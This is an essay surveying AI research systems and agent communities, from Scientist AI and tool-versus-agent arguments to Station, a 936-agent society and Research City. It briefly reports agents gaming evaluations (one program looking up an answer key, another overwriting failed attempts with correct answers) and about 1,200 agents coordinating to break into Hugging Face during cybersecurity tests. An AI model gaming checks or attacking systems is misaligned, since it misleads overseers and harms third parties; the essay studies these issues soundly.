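*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general tool called Scientist AI. One part, the world model, generates theories and gives more weight to those that fit the data better and are shorter. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial probability. The other part, the inference machine, uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true, and it keeps no memory between questions.

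Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Scientist AI has the first, lacks the second, and can act only by reporting probabilities. It could still direct experiments, in a repeating cycle:

1. The system weighs competing theories against the data.
2. It suggests experiments that are likely to tell the theories apart.
3. People carry out or simulate the experiments.
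4. The results join the data.

The system ranks experiments by information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about the theories. Suppose two theories are equally probable, and one gives a 90 per cent chance of a positive result while the other gives 10 per cent. The uncertainty starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.47 bits whatever the result, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If both theories predict the same chance of a positive result, the gain is zero, so watching random noise on a television would score nothing. But a bit of information about a trivial matter would score as highly as a bit about the cause of a disease, so people would still have to say which uncertainties matter.

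A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out its answers, and feeding back the results. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system could block answers that are too likely to cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument that this kind of predictor can forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent itself, but its guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agent. A tool that is bounded when people consult it can therefore become part of an unbounded system if a program consults it instead.

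### Whether tools can compete with agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, that AI systems which only advise will lose to systems which act, partly because waiting for human decisions slows them down. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, eight for work that AI can do and two for human decisions. Tools that do the AI's share a hundred times faster cut the cycle to 2.08 days. Research is then less than five times as fast as before, and human decisions take up 96 per cent of the cycle. A research community that lets AI make the decisions too will overtake one that leaves them to people.

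Competitions between teams of people and chess programs suggest that people may also come to do more harm than good when they choose among a program's results. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked among moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to the essay, human mistakes were increasingly deciding games. People were left mostly with preparing openings and looking for new ones, so the job they kept longest was choosing where to look for something new. This is a warning about having people choose among AI results, but chess has a fixed definition of winning and research does not.

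Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn. Choosing each measurement in an experiment based on the last can require far fewer measurements than fixing them all in advance. An agent can also behave like a tool whenever action is unhelpful, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

Drexler replies to the argument about speed that people can direct research without taking part in every cycle. They can set objectives, assess the results and watch for danger while the work continues. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and people can choose quickly if they have to. If people in the example above spend their two days only once every ten cycles, ten cycles take 2.8 days instead of 100, about 36 times as fast. But the community gains this speed by letting the tools make nine out of ten decisions about what to do next.

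The argument about learning partly depends on what counts as an agent. Gwern's examples of agency include a neural network that focuses on part of an image and a program that picks its own training data. A bounded tool can do both, and it can also test ten catalysts, choosing the next one after each result and stopping when it has found the best. The argument therefore gives good reasons to let tools choose their own steps, but much weaker reasons to let them choose which questions to work on.

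Customers may want agents rather than bounded tools. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists this among the questions Drexler says little about. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies build agents because users want them, and that training systems to be more effective tends to make them more agent-like even if no one intends it. Anyone building a community of bounded tools would therefore have to resist commercial pressure and keep checking that the tools stay bounded. Neither point shows that such a community would fail at research, since both concern what companies will build.

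### AI tools and the range of topics scientists study

Scientists have used AI tools for decades while choosing their own topics, so their publications offer a partial test of this design. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify 310,957 of them (0.75 per cent) as using AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

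Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Both advantages remained among scientists in similar early-career positions. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders after an average of 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues had another model convert each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For equal-sized batches of papers with and without AI, they found the average point, c, and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper:

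Knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of some 200 subfields. AI papers were also more concentrated on a few subjects. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. More people were therefore working on the same popular result without building on each other's work.

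The most likely cause of the narrowing was the availability of data, because scientists used AI most where data was already plentiful. Funding and the original popularity of topics did not explain it. Individual AI papers did not explain it either, since the work that cited each one was slightly broader in scope than the work that cited a typical non-AI paper.

This is strong evidence that AI papers cluster, but weaker evidence that AI is narrowing science as a whole. Hao and colleagues compare AI papers with other papers, and the AI papers, which are the smaller group, could cluster while the total range of topics stayed the same. Abstracts that all mention neural networks may also look more alike than their subjects are. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause, and most of their evidence predates language models. A randomised experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver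 Hauser, published in 2024, supports a causal effect in a different setting. They let some of about 300 writers see story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated those writers' stories as more creative on average, but the stories were also more alike.

### Similar ideas from different models

Language models make the problem worse if they suggest the same ideas to everyone. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked more than 100 researchers to write or review ideas for studies of language models. Reviewers judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas more novel than the human experts' ideas. But when the model generated 4,000 ideas on one topic, only about 200 were distinct. So each proposal can look original to a reviewer who sees only a few, even though the whole collection is narrow.

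Switching models may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 language models on requests that have many good answers. When 25 of the models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all of the metaphors compared time to either a river or a weaver. Models from different companies sometimes produced the same phrases.

Part of the cause may be human selection during training. Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues argued in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that people who rate answers prefer familiar-sounding text, so training on those ratings makes models more conventional. When the researchers asked models for several answers with the probability of each, instead of a single answer, the answers in creative writing were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Evidently the models still had some of the missing variety, and a better request could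 recover it. Developers have since replaced the models in all these studies, so a builder should repeat the measurements on whichever models the community uses.

### Four thousand problems and 722 manuscripts

The clearest recent example of bounded research came from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. The model's task was bounded because it did not have to find the problems or decide whether they were worth solving.

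These results show that a community can produce a lot of new mathematics without AI explorers as long as it has a stock of good questions. People built up that stock over decades. Quanta Magazine describes part of it, a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom had catalogued nearly 1,000 problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", some because someone had found an old proof. If tools now solve problems faster than people can pose good ones, the problems still open will increasingly be those the tools cannot solve. The 722 manuscripts do not show whether a tool could have posed good new problems to replace the solved ones.

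Finding answers is now cheap. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released two months earlier, the tokens needed to solve ten substantial problems would have cost about $2,000 in total. People then worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote a computer-checkable proof of each result. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45 per cent of the papers in the October release came with such proofs. That leaves nearly 400 for people to check by other means, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. Even a perfect proof checker would only establish that a theorem was true, so people would still have to decide which of the 372 advances were worth building on.

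### How much people can read

Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv before journals review them, and volunteer moderators briefly check each one. *No. 028* (Torres, 2026) reports that monthly submissions rose from about 9,900 in September 2016 to about 40,400 in September 2026. Submissions in the AI category grew about sixfold in the last two of those years. The surge led to some 9,000 support tickets, and on October 1 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Times Higher Education reported that October's total still reached a record 42,152. The number of people who submit can keep growing under the limit, which also blocks a person's third paper in a month regardless of its quality.

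Moderators could once reject many bad papers because they contained obvious errors. Torres also reports a warning from the mathematician Eric Dolores-Cuenca that future paper mills, businesses that sell papers to researchers who want publications, may sell correct proofs. Checking for errors would not filter out these papers, so readers would have to judge their importance, which takes longer. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, quotes a comparison between using AI to speed up science and adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth causes the delay.

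Reading more results less carefully can lead to worse choices. Suppose the quality of results follows a bell curve, and a selector picks the one that looks best. Its expected quality is the expected lead of the best result over the average, multiplied by the correlation between the selector's judgement and true quality. The correlations below are invented, but they show the trade-off for a selector with a fixed number of hours:

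| Results read | Correlation between judgement and quality | Expected quality of the choice, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, the selector ends up with a worse choice when given a hundred times as many results. More output helps only if something else, such as a proof checker, sorts it first without discarding the best results.

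People's judgement of untested ideas seems to be unreliable. In a follow-up published in 2025, Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas written by people or by a language model. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's apparent advantage disappeared. Small trials may therefore be a better way to choose among ideas than more reviews of written proposals.

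### Preserving variety and noticing its loss

Variety can disappear when the tools generate ideas, when an automatic filter sorts them, or when people choose among them. People can preserve it at the first stage by writing down their own questions before they see the tools' suggestions. A program can then group near-duplicates so that the people choosing read one example of each idea. The community should keep the other versions, because two proposals that look alike may differ in a detail that matters later.

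The link with data availability suggests another measure, reserving part of the budget for subjects with little data. Hao and colleagues recommend AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of observations as well as analyse old ones, and the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a page about the same project, calls for systems "tuned to surprise". Scientist AI's rule of choosing experiments for information gain might help, because theories disagree most where evidence is scarce, so the rule could lead away from the well-studied subjects that attract ordinary AI tools.

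Several people who each choose projects with their own budget will preserve more variety than one committee that has to agree, because a strange project then needs only one supporter.

The builder can detect a loss by sorting projects by topic and calculating the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each topic's share of the projects. If 100 projects are spread evenly over eight topics, the entropy is about 3 bits. If 65 projects later crowd into one topic and each of the others keeps five, it falls to 1.9 bits, less than it would be for four equally popular topics. A count of topics would still be eight. Knowledge extent could also miss the change because it depends only on the farthest project, so one unusual project can keep it high.

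Measuring the entropy at each stage shows where the variety went:

| Where variety falls | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| In the tools' first proposals | Similar models, requests or data | The requests, the data or the source of questions |
| Between the proposals and the shortlist | The automatic filter | The scoring rule, or a random sample that bypasses it |
| Between the shortlist and people's choices | The selectors' tastes or lack of time | The number of selectors, their budgets or their workload |

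The builder also needs to know whether people are still choosing. Tomašev and colleagues describe a hybrid in which AI agents set the objectives and give people only narrow tasks. A community could drift towards this while people still sign every approval. The builder could test for this drift by planting a few proposals with serious but findable flaws among the real ones. If people approve the flawed proposals as readily as the sound ones, the tools or their filters are making the selection.

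## Communities of AI research agents

The idea of organising AI programs like a community of scientists is much older than language models. William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt, computer scientists at MIT, set it out in 1981 in *The Scientific Community Metaphor*. They noted that scientists work in parallel and disagree, with no central authority to settle who is right. A published result stays on the record even if a later one contradicts it, and it can help people who were already looking for it as well as those who need it only years later.

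Kornfeld and Hewitt wanted problem-solving programs to share these features. In their programming language, Ether, many small programs monitored a shared record of claims and goals, and each reacted to new items of a particular kind. Some worked to prove a claim while others worked to refute it, and "sponsors" allocated processing power to each effort. Each program was a bounded tool, since it did one fixed thing and did not choose what came next. The communities built since 2025 have far more capable members. These are research agents, AI systems built on language models that plan and carry out research with tools.

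### Four ways to organise research agents

Asaria and colleagues compare three common ways of organising AI research agents with a fourth they favour. One of the three, the pipeline, takes a single project through fixed stages. AI Scientist-v2, for example, explores a tree of possible experiments in four stages and then writes a paper. A pipeline suits a question that someone has already chosen, but the organisation ends when the project does.

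A central planner decides what every other agent does. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, for example, a root agent divides the work among the others. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a looser version in a laboratory that takes measurements on diamond. Several agents propose questions independently, and a principal-investigator agent judges them on novelty, logic, significance and feasibility. A planner can prevent duplicated work, but it has to predict which questions will turn out well, and Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge gives reason to doubt that it can.

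A swarm has no such controller and few rules. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic, sometimes as broad as a whole field, but no scientific ideas, and told them to make "real, correct, useful progress" without stopping. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and had proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth. Few other research agents have had so much freedom to choose their questions. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review the results fully, so it is too early to know how many are new or valuable.

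The fourth way is to let agents choose their own questions but to design the institutions that review, fund and publish their work. Several researchers have borrowed one institution of science at a time. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) gave separate laboratories of agents a shared preprint server so each could build on the others' reports. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first conference whose main authors and reviewers were AI agents. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) reports on MoltJournal, which has no editor-in-chief. Its software enforces five rules, and agents can earn the right to publish only by writing adequate reviews.

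| Organisation | Who decides what each agent works on | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | The designer, who fixes the stages in advance | Nothing carries over to the next project |
| Central planner | One supervising agent | The planner backs the wrong questions |
| Swarm | Each agent | Agents duplicate work and follow one another |
| Designed institution | Agents propose, and reviewers decide what to fund | Reviewers' biases, and lasting rewards for early winners |

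Asaria and colleagues favour institutions partly because they expect any large population of agents to organise itself anyway. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests divided up among themselves the work of breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is a single case, and the agents were trying to hack rather than do research.

### How Station works

*The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) introduced Station, a virtual research centre with no central controller. It lies somewhere between a swarm and a designed institution. Time runs in "ticks", in each of which every agent reads what is new to it and replies once. In the most recent experiments, six agents worked at a time: three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of Claude Opus 4.8 and one of GPT-5.5.

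The agents move between rooms with different functions. In the Research Center, an agent describes an experiment in words, and a coding assistant writes and runs the program. In the Archive Room, agents submit papers to an AI reviewer, and accepted papers stay there for others to read and cite. Other rooms offer private mail, a public forum and live chat.

An agent leaves after at most 150 ticks, and the system replaces it with a new one that runs on the same model. The new agent can continue an earlier agent's line of research, inheriting its name and private notes, or start its own line. For its first 20 ticks, it can read only its own line's records. This delays the early agreement that is a problem in Zollman's model. As in TerraLingua, the models do not change during a run, so the community can retain what it learns only in writing.

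### New mathematics and withheld findings

*Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports on Station's work in mathematics. In addition to two case studies, the agents tackled 12 problems from a catalogue for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that improves programs by repeatedly changing and testing them. They obtained results new to the literature on five problems. These include new arrangements of 604 equal balls that all touch a central ball in 11-dimensional space, and a much better lower bound for an Erdős problem about how evenly the differences between two sets of numbers can be spread.

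The agents also wrote theorems and analyses explaining why their constructions work, which makes it easier for mathematicians to build on them. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, this should help an observer learn from the results as well as be surprised by them. But people chose the problems, and each construction could be checked against a definite mathematical standard.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested agents without giving them a score. They call a task "open-ended" if it has no objective measure of progress, which is different from calling a system open-ended because it keeps producing new things. They gave agents the main questions of three recent papers on neural networks and the models or software needed to study them, but withheld the findings. The agents had no internet access and received no help during a run. Before the runs,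 Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. They counted a part as recovered only if the final report stated it and gave evidence for it.

| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, with three different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network plan ahead? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
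| How do networks with memory represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

An AI system did the scoring, but a human expert who assessed six reports without knowing which system had written them agreed with 64 of its 66 judgements. Du and Chung also gave the rival systems at least as much time for experiments. Station did not win by writing more, since its agents had already recovered 61.2 per cent of the findings after 100 ticks, when they had produced roughly as much text as Codex Multiagent-v2.

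Some models may have seen the earliest of the three papers during training. But the rivals used the same or similar models and recovered much less, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the difference. It is harder to tell which part of Station produced its lead, because Station mixed models from three companies while each rival used one, and the systems also organised their work differently. Du and Chung therefore do not attribute the lead to the lack of a central controller.

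After tick 100, the recovery rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points in the remaining 200 ticks. The rate counts only findings on a fixed list, so the agents could have made other discoveries. To check, Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 research proposals that went beyond its findings. The author gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5 because they focused on minor details. This suggests that much of the extra work was of little interest, at least to that expert.

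### Persistence by rule

For these experiments, Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep agents from abandoning hard questions for easy ones. One agent becomes the Supervisor, and every other established agent must send it a research proposal and commit to that direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor checks progress about every ten ticks and refuses almost all requests to change direction. It may not run experiments, publish papers or suggest topics, so the other agents still choose what to study.

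The other mechanism, Meta Reflection, makes each agent stop every 50 ticks and review its own work in the role of an outside human expert. People wrote the review instructions. Some tell the agent to look for exaggerated claims or endless small variations on one method, and others tell it to plan the next 60 ticks or question an assumption that everyone shares. One agent had been studying how the game-playing network kept track of walls. After a review, it applied the same method to the boxes the network had to push, which led it back to the question of planning.

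When Du and Chung removed both mechanisms, recovery on the planning question fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent, and the average project shortened from 67 ticks to 55.5. The agents still found signals inside the network that predicted its future moves, but were less likely to test whether changing those signals changed its plans. Du and Chung removed the mechanisms together, so the experiment does not show which one mattered more. The best rival recovered 19.2 per cent on this question, so the two mechanisms account for about 18 points of Station's 57-point lead, or a little under a third.

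Some of the agents' persistence in this community came from a rule. A scheduler could impose the same rule on bounded tools by assigning experiments on one topic until 60 ticks had passed. Persistence is half of what defines an explorer, so if a rule can supply it, the case for explorers depends more on their ability to choose good questions. In every Station study, people set the main question and the agents chose only how to approach it.

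Two further tasks had no earlier paper to rediscover. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a language model that prefers, say, cats can pass on this preference to another model through training data that contains only numbers. The agents found that the effect was strongest with a moderate number of adjustable parameters. Human researchers independently published the same finding, but later work showed that the pattern disappears with better training settings and enough data. The agents also found, apparently for the first time, that when the transfer failed, training only the network's early layers restored it. Du and Chung confirmed this for five animals. In one test, the share of answers naming owls rose from about 1 to 24 per cent.

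The other task was to reduce mistakes by models that describe images. The agents halved the output of part of the last two layers, which raised one model's score from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 new examples, the same model gained only 0.8 percentage points, although another model gained 12.7. The agents had found a real effect but tested too few examples to know its size, so other members of a community would need to repeat such tests before building on the results.

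### A society of 936 agents

A much larger study ran for twelve weeks in 2026. Its 936 agents worked in 35 laboratories run by people and produced 936 studies. The agents did more rigorous research than people but introduced far fewer new concepts, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026). Maier's fuller account, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), qualifies both findings.

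Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, led the project, which grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People chose the research topics and supplied the hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents shared a preprint server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had set up themselves. Most experiments used small language models, so other agents could check a result by running its code.

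Some good habits appeared without anyone imposing them. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own claims before publishing a study. Once negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, agents cited both equally often. Only 22.6 per cent of all studies reported that their main hypothesis was right.

In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. These reviews were of little use if the referees read only the text. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, such referees noticed the flaw in 11, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. Reading the code worked better, and the agent that edited the journal found a serious fault within 15 minutes in each of the three submissions it checked this way. One program had looked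 up the answer key, and another had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer.

A second agent then found that benchmark answers had leaked into its own experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent. The agents were worse at interpreting their results. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent treated this as proof of no effect.

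The researchers had two Gemini models rate 202 of the agents' studies and 202 similar human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored about two points higher on rigour and on how well their claims matched their evidence, but 0.39 points lower on novelty and 0.30 lower on significance. Their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints, so the advantage may be due to the first laboratory's procedures rather than to the society of agents.

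The ratings are also open to doubt. In the same project, all 21 setups for judging text failed a simple check that used papers with scrambled words. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that automated judges agreed only weakly with experts in a survey of 6,749 scientists.

The novelty gap was much larger in a second comparison, on continual learning, which concerns how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. It set 125 agent studies against 166 papers that leading conferences had accepted:

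| | Agent studies | Human conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one | 11% | 76% |

This comparison favours people, because conferences reject many papers and prefer novel ones, while the agents' studies had passed no such filter. The true gap in novelty probably lies between the small difference in the Gemini ratings and the very large one in this table. Still, most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves and did not try to solve it. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

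The society also did little to accumulate results. Its chains of citations, in which one study cites another that cites a third, were no deeper than predicted by a random baseline, which plays much the same role as a neutral shadow. A citation is only a rough sign that one study builds on another, and twelve weeks is a short time for long chains to form. But agents can write a study much faster than people, so one would expect some progress if they were using one another's work.

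In separate trials, showing agents one another's scores made them converge on an early leader, much as in Zollman's model. Many agents ran on the same few models and shared the same blind spots, so adding reviewers did not always help. Torres describes a similar problem in a protein design competition, where one team's reviewer agent caught some errors but missed others because it shared the other agents' assumptions.

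### A city with grants and a mayor

With Research City, Asaria and colleagues try to design the institutions from the start. Its main members are principal investigators, agents that keep their identity, memory and research approach from one project to the next. Language models tend to produce similar ideas, so each principal investigator also has a role and a tolerance for risk. Mavericks propose unusual work, followers extend what has already succeeded, and skeptics try to replicate or refute other members' results. The first two roles come from Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, but the original results of those simulations depended on programming errors, so the best mixture of roles is still unknown.

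The city pays for research in four steps:

1. A human "mayor" issues a call, a short text that states a broad aim, a budget and a deadline, and sends it to some or all of the laboratories.
2. Each principal investigator in those laboratories writes a proposal or explains why the work is not worth doing.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One considers the method, one the value for money and one whether the idea is a bold bet worth making.
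4. The best proposals receive computing time, and any left over returns to the common pool.

A principal investigator that wins a grant directs about a hundred other agents. These agents work as a pipeline because the question is now fixed. The mayor can change the calls, the invitations, the judges' instructions and the total budget, but cannot tell a principal investigator what to study. Members read one another's papers only at occasional conferences, so that different approaches have time to develop before everyone sees which is ahead.

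Asaria and colleagues count about ten thousand researchers in the city, but only the few hundred principal investigators can propose questions. When they wrote, the laboratories had submitted about 150 proposals, and a few tens had become projects. Proposals take an agent little effort, and one small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred. The boldness judge scored the same proposals about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other two judges did. Either that judge was too harsh or the agents had few bold ideas, and nobody has yet tested which is true.

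The mayor's first aim was to improve pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. The laboratories chose to study "growth", a known technique for building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One laboratory measured a small gain but raised the question of whether the total should include the computing used to train the small model. In response to a later call, a different laboratory proposed to rebuild the experiment and include all the computing. It reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing.

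Other laboratories tested the claim and got differing results. The laboratory that reported the saving had run each version of its experiment three times, and the differences between repeats were nearly a hundred times smaller than the gain. But the repeats changed only the random starting values, so they measure how much luck affects the training, not whether the result depends on that laboratory's data or settings. Its data differed from those in the earlier study. The mayor has issued a call to settle the disagreement. No outside reviewers have yet examined the papers.

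Even if the saving turns out to be wrong, the agents in this episode built on earlier work, which the society of 936 agents seldom did. One laboratory raised a question, a second answered it and others checked the answer. However, the mayor, who is human, supplied some of the links between projects by reading the papers and writing each new call in response.

Asaria and colleagues suspect that a central planner would have missed the question about counting, because it would have had to recognise the problem in advance. They have not yet tested this guess by comparing their city with a planner or a swarm that has the same computing budget, although they designed the city to allow the comparison. They cite one small precedent, in which 16 agents with principal investigators, review panels and reputations produced more novel and better findings than 16 working independently. That result supports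 some organisation over none, but is little evidence that institutions outperform a planner.

### Teams against single agents

Comparisons with equal budgets do exist for smaller teams. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a decentralised team of agents that works on problems with a numerical score. The agents read a shared record of experiments, which includes failures so that nobody repeats them, and form groups around promising hypotheses. Other agents criticise each proposal before anyone uses computing time on it.

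In one test, AutoScientists reached a set standard in training a small language model 1.9 times as fast as Autoresearch, which uses a single agent. The difference was clearer when both started from a program that earlier searches had already improved, with AutoScientists finding seven further improvements and Autoresearch finding none. On 24 biomedical tasks, AutoScientists reached an average leaderboard percentile of 74.4, about eight per cent better than the strongest earlier AI agent.

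The team also developed a method for predicting how mutations affect the binding of a coronavirus protein to human cells. Gao and colleagues then applied it unchanged to all 217 data sets in a collection on protein mutations, and it beat the previous best method by 6.5 per cent. The society of 936 agents rarely moved from one answer to a general method in this way. *CORAL* (2026) also supports the use of teams. Its four agents shared a lasting memory and found solutions that a single agent missed even when given four times the computing power.

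These results are good evidence that several agents can keep improving a solution after one agent has stalled. They do not settle whether the agents should organise themselves, because a team under a planner might also beat a single agent. As with Avida's rewarded operations, someone other than the agents decided what would count as success, so a team that reached the top score would have no reason to go on.

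### The same communities with bounded tools

All these communities consist of research agents that can plan and adjust a series of experiments, so they don't show whether a community of bounded tools could do the same. Most of the agents are only partly explorers, because they choose their own directions but usually within a question or field that people have set.

The comparison would require few changes to existing systems. In Research City, writing a proposal is already a bounded task, but a principal investigator is more than a tool because it keeps its memory, approach and reputation between calls for proposals. The builder could run a second version of the city that sends the same calls to tools that read the city's library, write one proposal and stop. Both versions should have the same computing budget. The calls should name no topic, because otherwise the mayor would supply much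 of the question. The mayor would also have to write the whole series in advance, or the later calls would help one version more than the other.

A similar test in Station would keep the shared archive but remove the private notes and inherited identities. One tool would read the archive and propose a direction, and a scheduler would assign other tools experiments in that direction for 60 ticks. If this version did as well as the original, the agents' own continuity would matter little for that kind of research.

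To test for lasting novelty, the builder would have to run both versions well past the point where Station's recovery rate levelled off and count the new methods that other members were still using. A neutral shadow that funded proposals at random would show how many methods survive by luck. On the planning question, the results of Station's three runs differed by only 9 percentage points, so three runs of each version could reveal a gap as large as the 18 points in the Supervisor experiment. On the language-model question, the results differed by 24 points, so three runs could easily miss an 18-point gap.

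## Telling whether the community has itself become an agent

Replacing explorers with bounded tools removes the goals of a community's members, but the community itself may still have goals. A firm can pursue profit through employees who care mainly about their own work, and a research community could pursue an aim that none of its members has. Inspecting the members one at a time would not reveal that aim. Philosophers use the term "group agent" for a collective that has its own representations and goals and can act on them.

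### Beliefs, goals and action

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for agency, which build on earlier work with Philip Pettit:

- The entity has representational states, which encode how things are.
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be.
- It can act on its surroundings in line with both.

Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get it meets all three conditions. None of the conditions requires a brain, so a firm can meet them too. Its accounts and market reports describe its situation, its board sets objectives, and its staff act on them. List suggests thinking of a group agent as an AI system that runs on social hardware instead of electronics.

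Many collectives do not meet the conditions for agency. The pedestrians on a street are only a collection of people. Workers on strike share an aim and act together, but List still attributes the agency to the individual workers. By the same reasoning, a hundred AI agents with the same assignment are not automatically a group agent.

List argues that some group agents are real because social scientists cannot explain certain collectives without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as rational profit-maximisers, and political scientists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed testing such cases by treating something as an agent and seeing whether the resulting predictions are good. Dennett thinks that being an agent consists only in passing this test, whereas List takes passing it as evidence that the three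 conditions hold.

### Three reviewers and an inconsistent group

An agent's beliefs have to fit together well enough to guide action, and a group can fail at this even if all its members succeed. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a community should build on a new result. They agree that the community should do so only if the result is correct (p) and important (q).

| | p: correct | q: important | p and q: build on it |
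|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts, where a majority of judges may find that a contract was valid, a majority that the defendant broke it, and a majority that the defendant is not liable. Pettit recognised that it can affect any group that decides connected questions, and named it the discursive dilemma. In a sharper example, three employees vote on giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, yet all three employees oppose the plan.

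List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They set three requirements for a procedure that turns individual judgements into group judgements:

- Universal domain: it works for every combination of judgements that rational members might hold.
- Anonymity: it gives every member's judgements the same weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

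No procedure can meet all three conditions and always give the group a rational set of judgements. "Rational" here means that the group takes a side on every proposition, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

The three reviewers' votes show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of yes votes can matter, and the same number must have the same effect on every proposition. In the table, p has two votes, q has two, "p and q" has one, and its opposite, "not both p and q", has two. If two votes are enough, the group accepts p, q and "not both", which is a contradiction. If two votes are not enough, the group rejects "not both" and must accept "p and q" to take a side, but it has also failed to accept p, which follows from "p and q".

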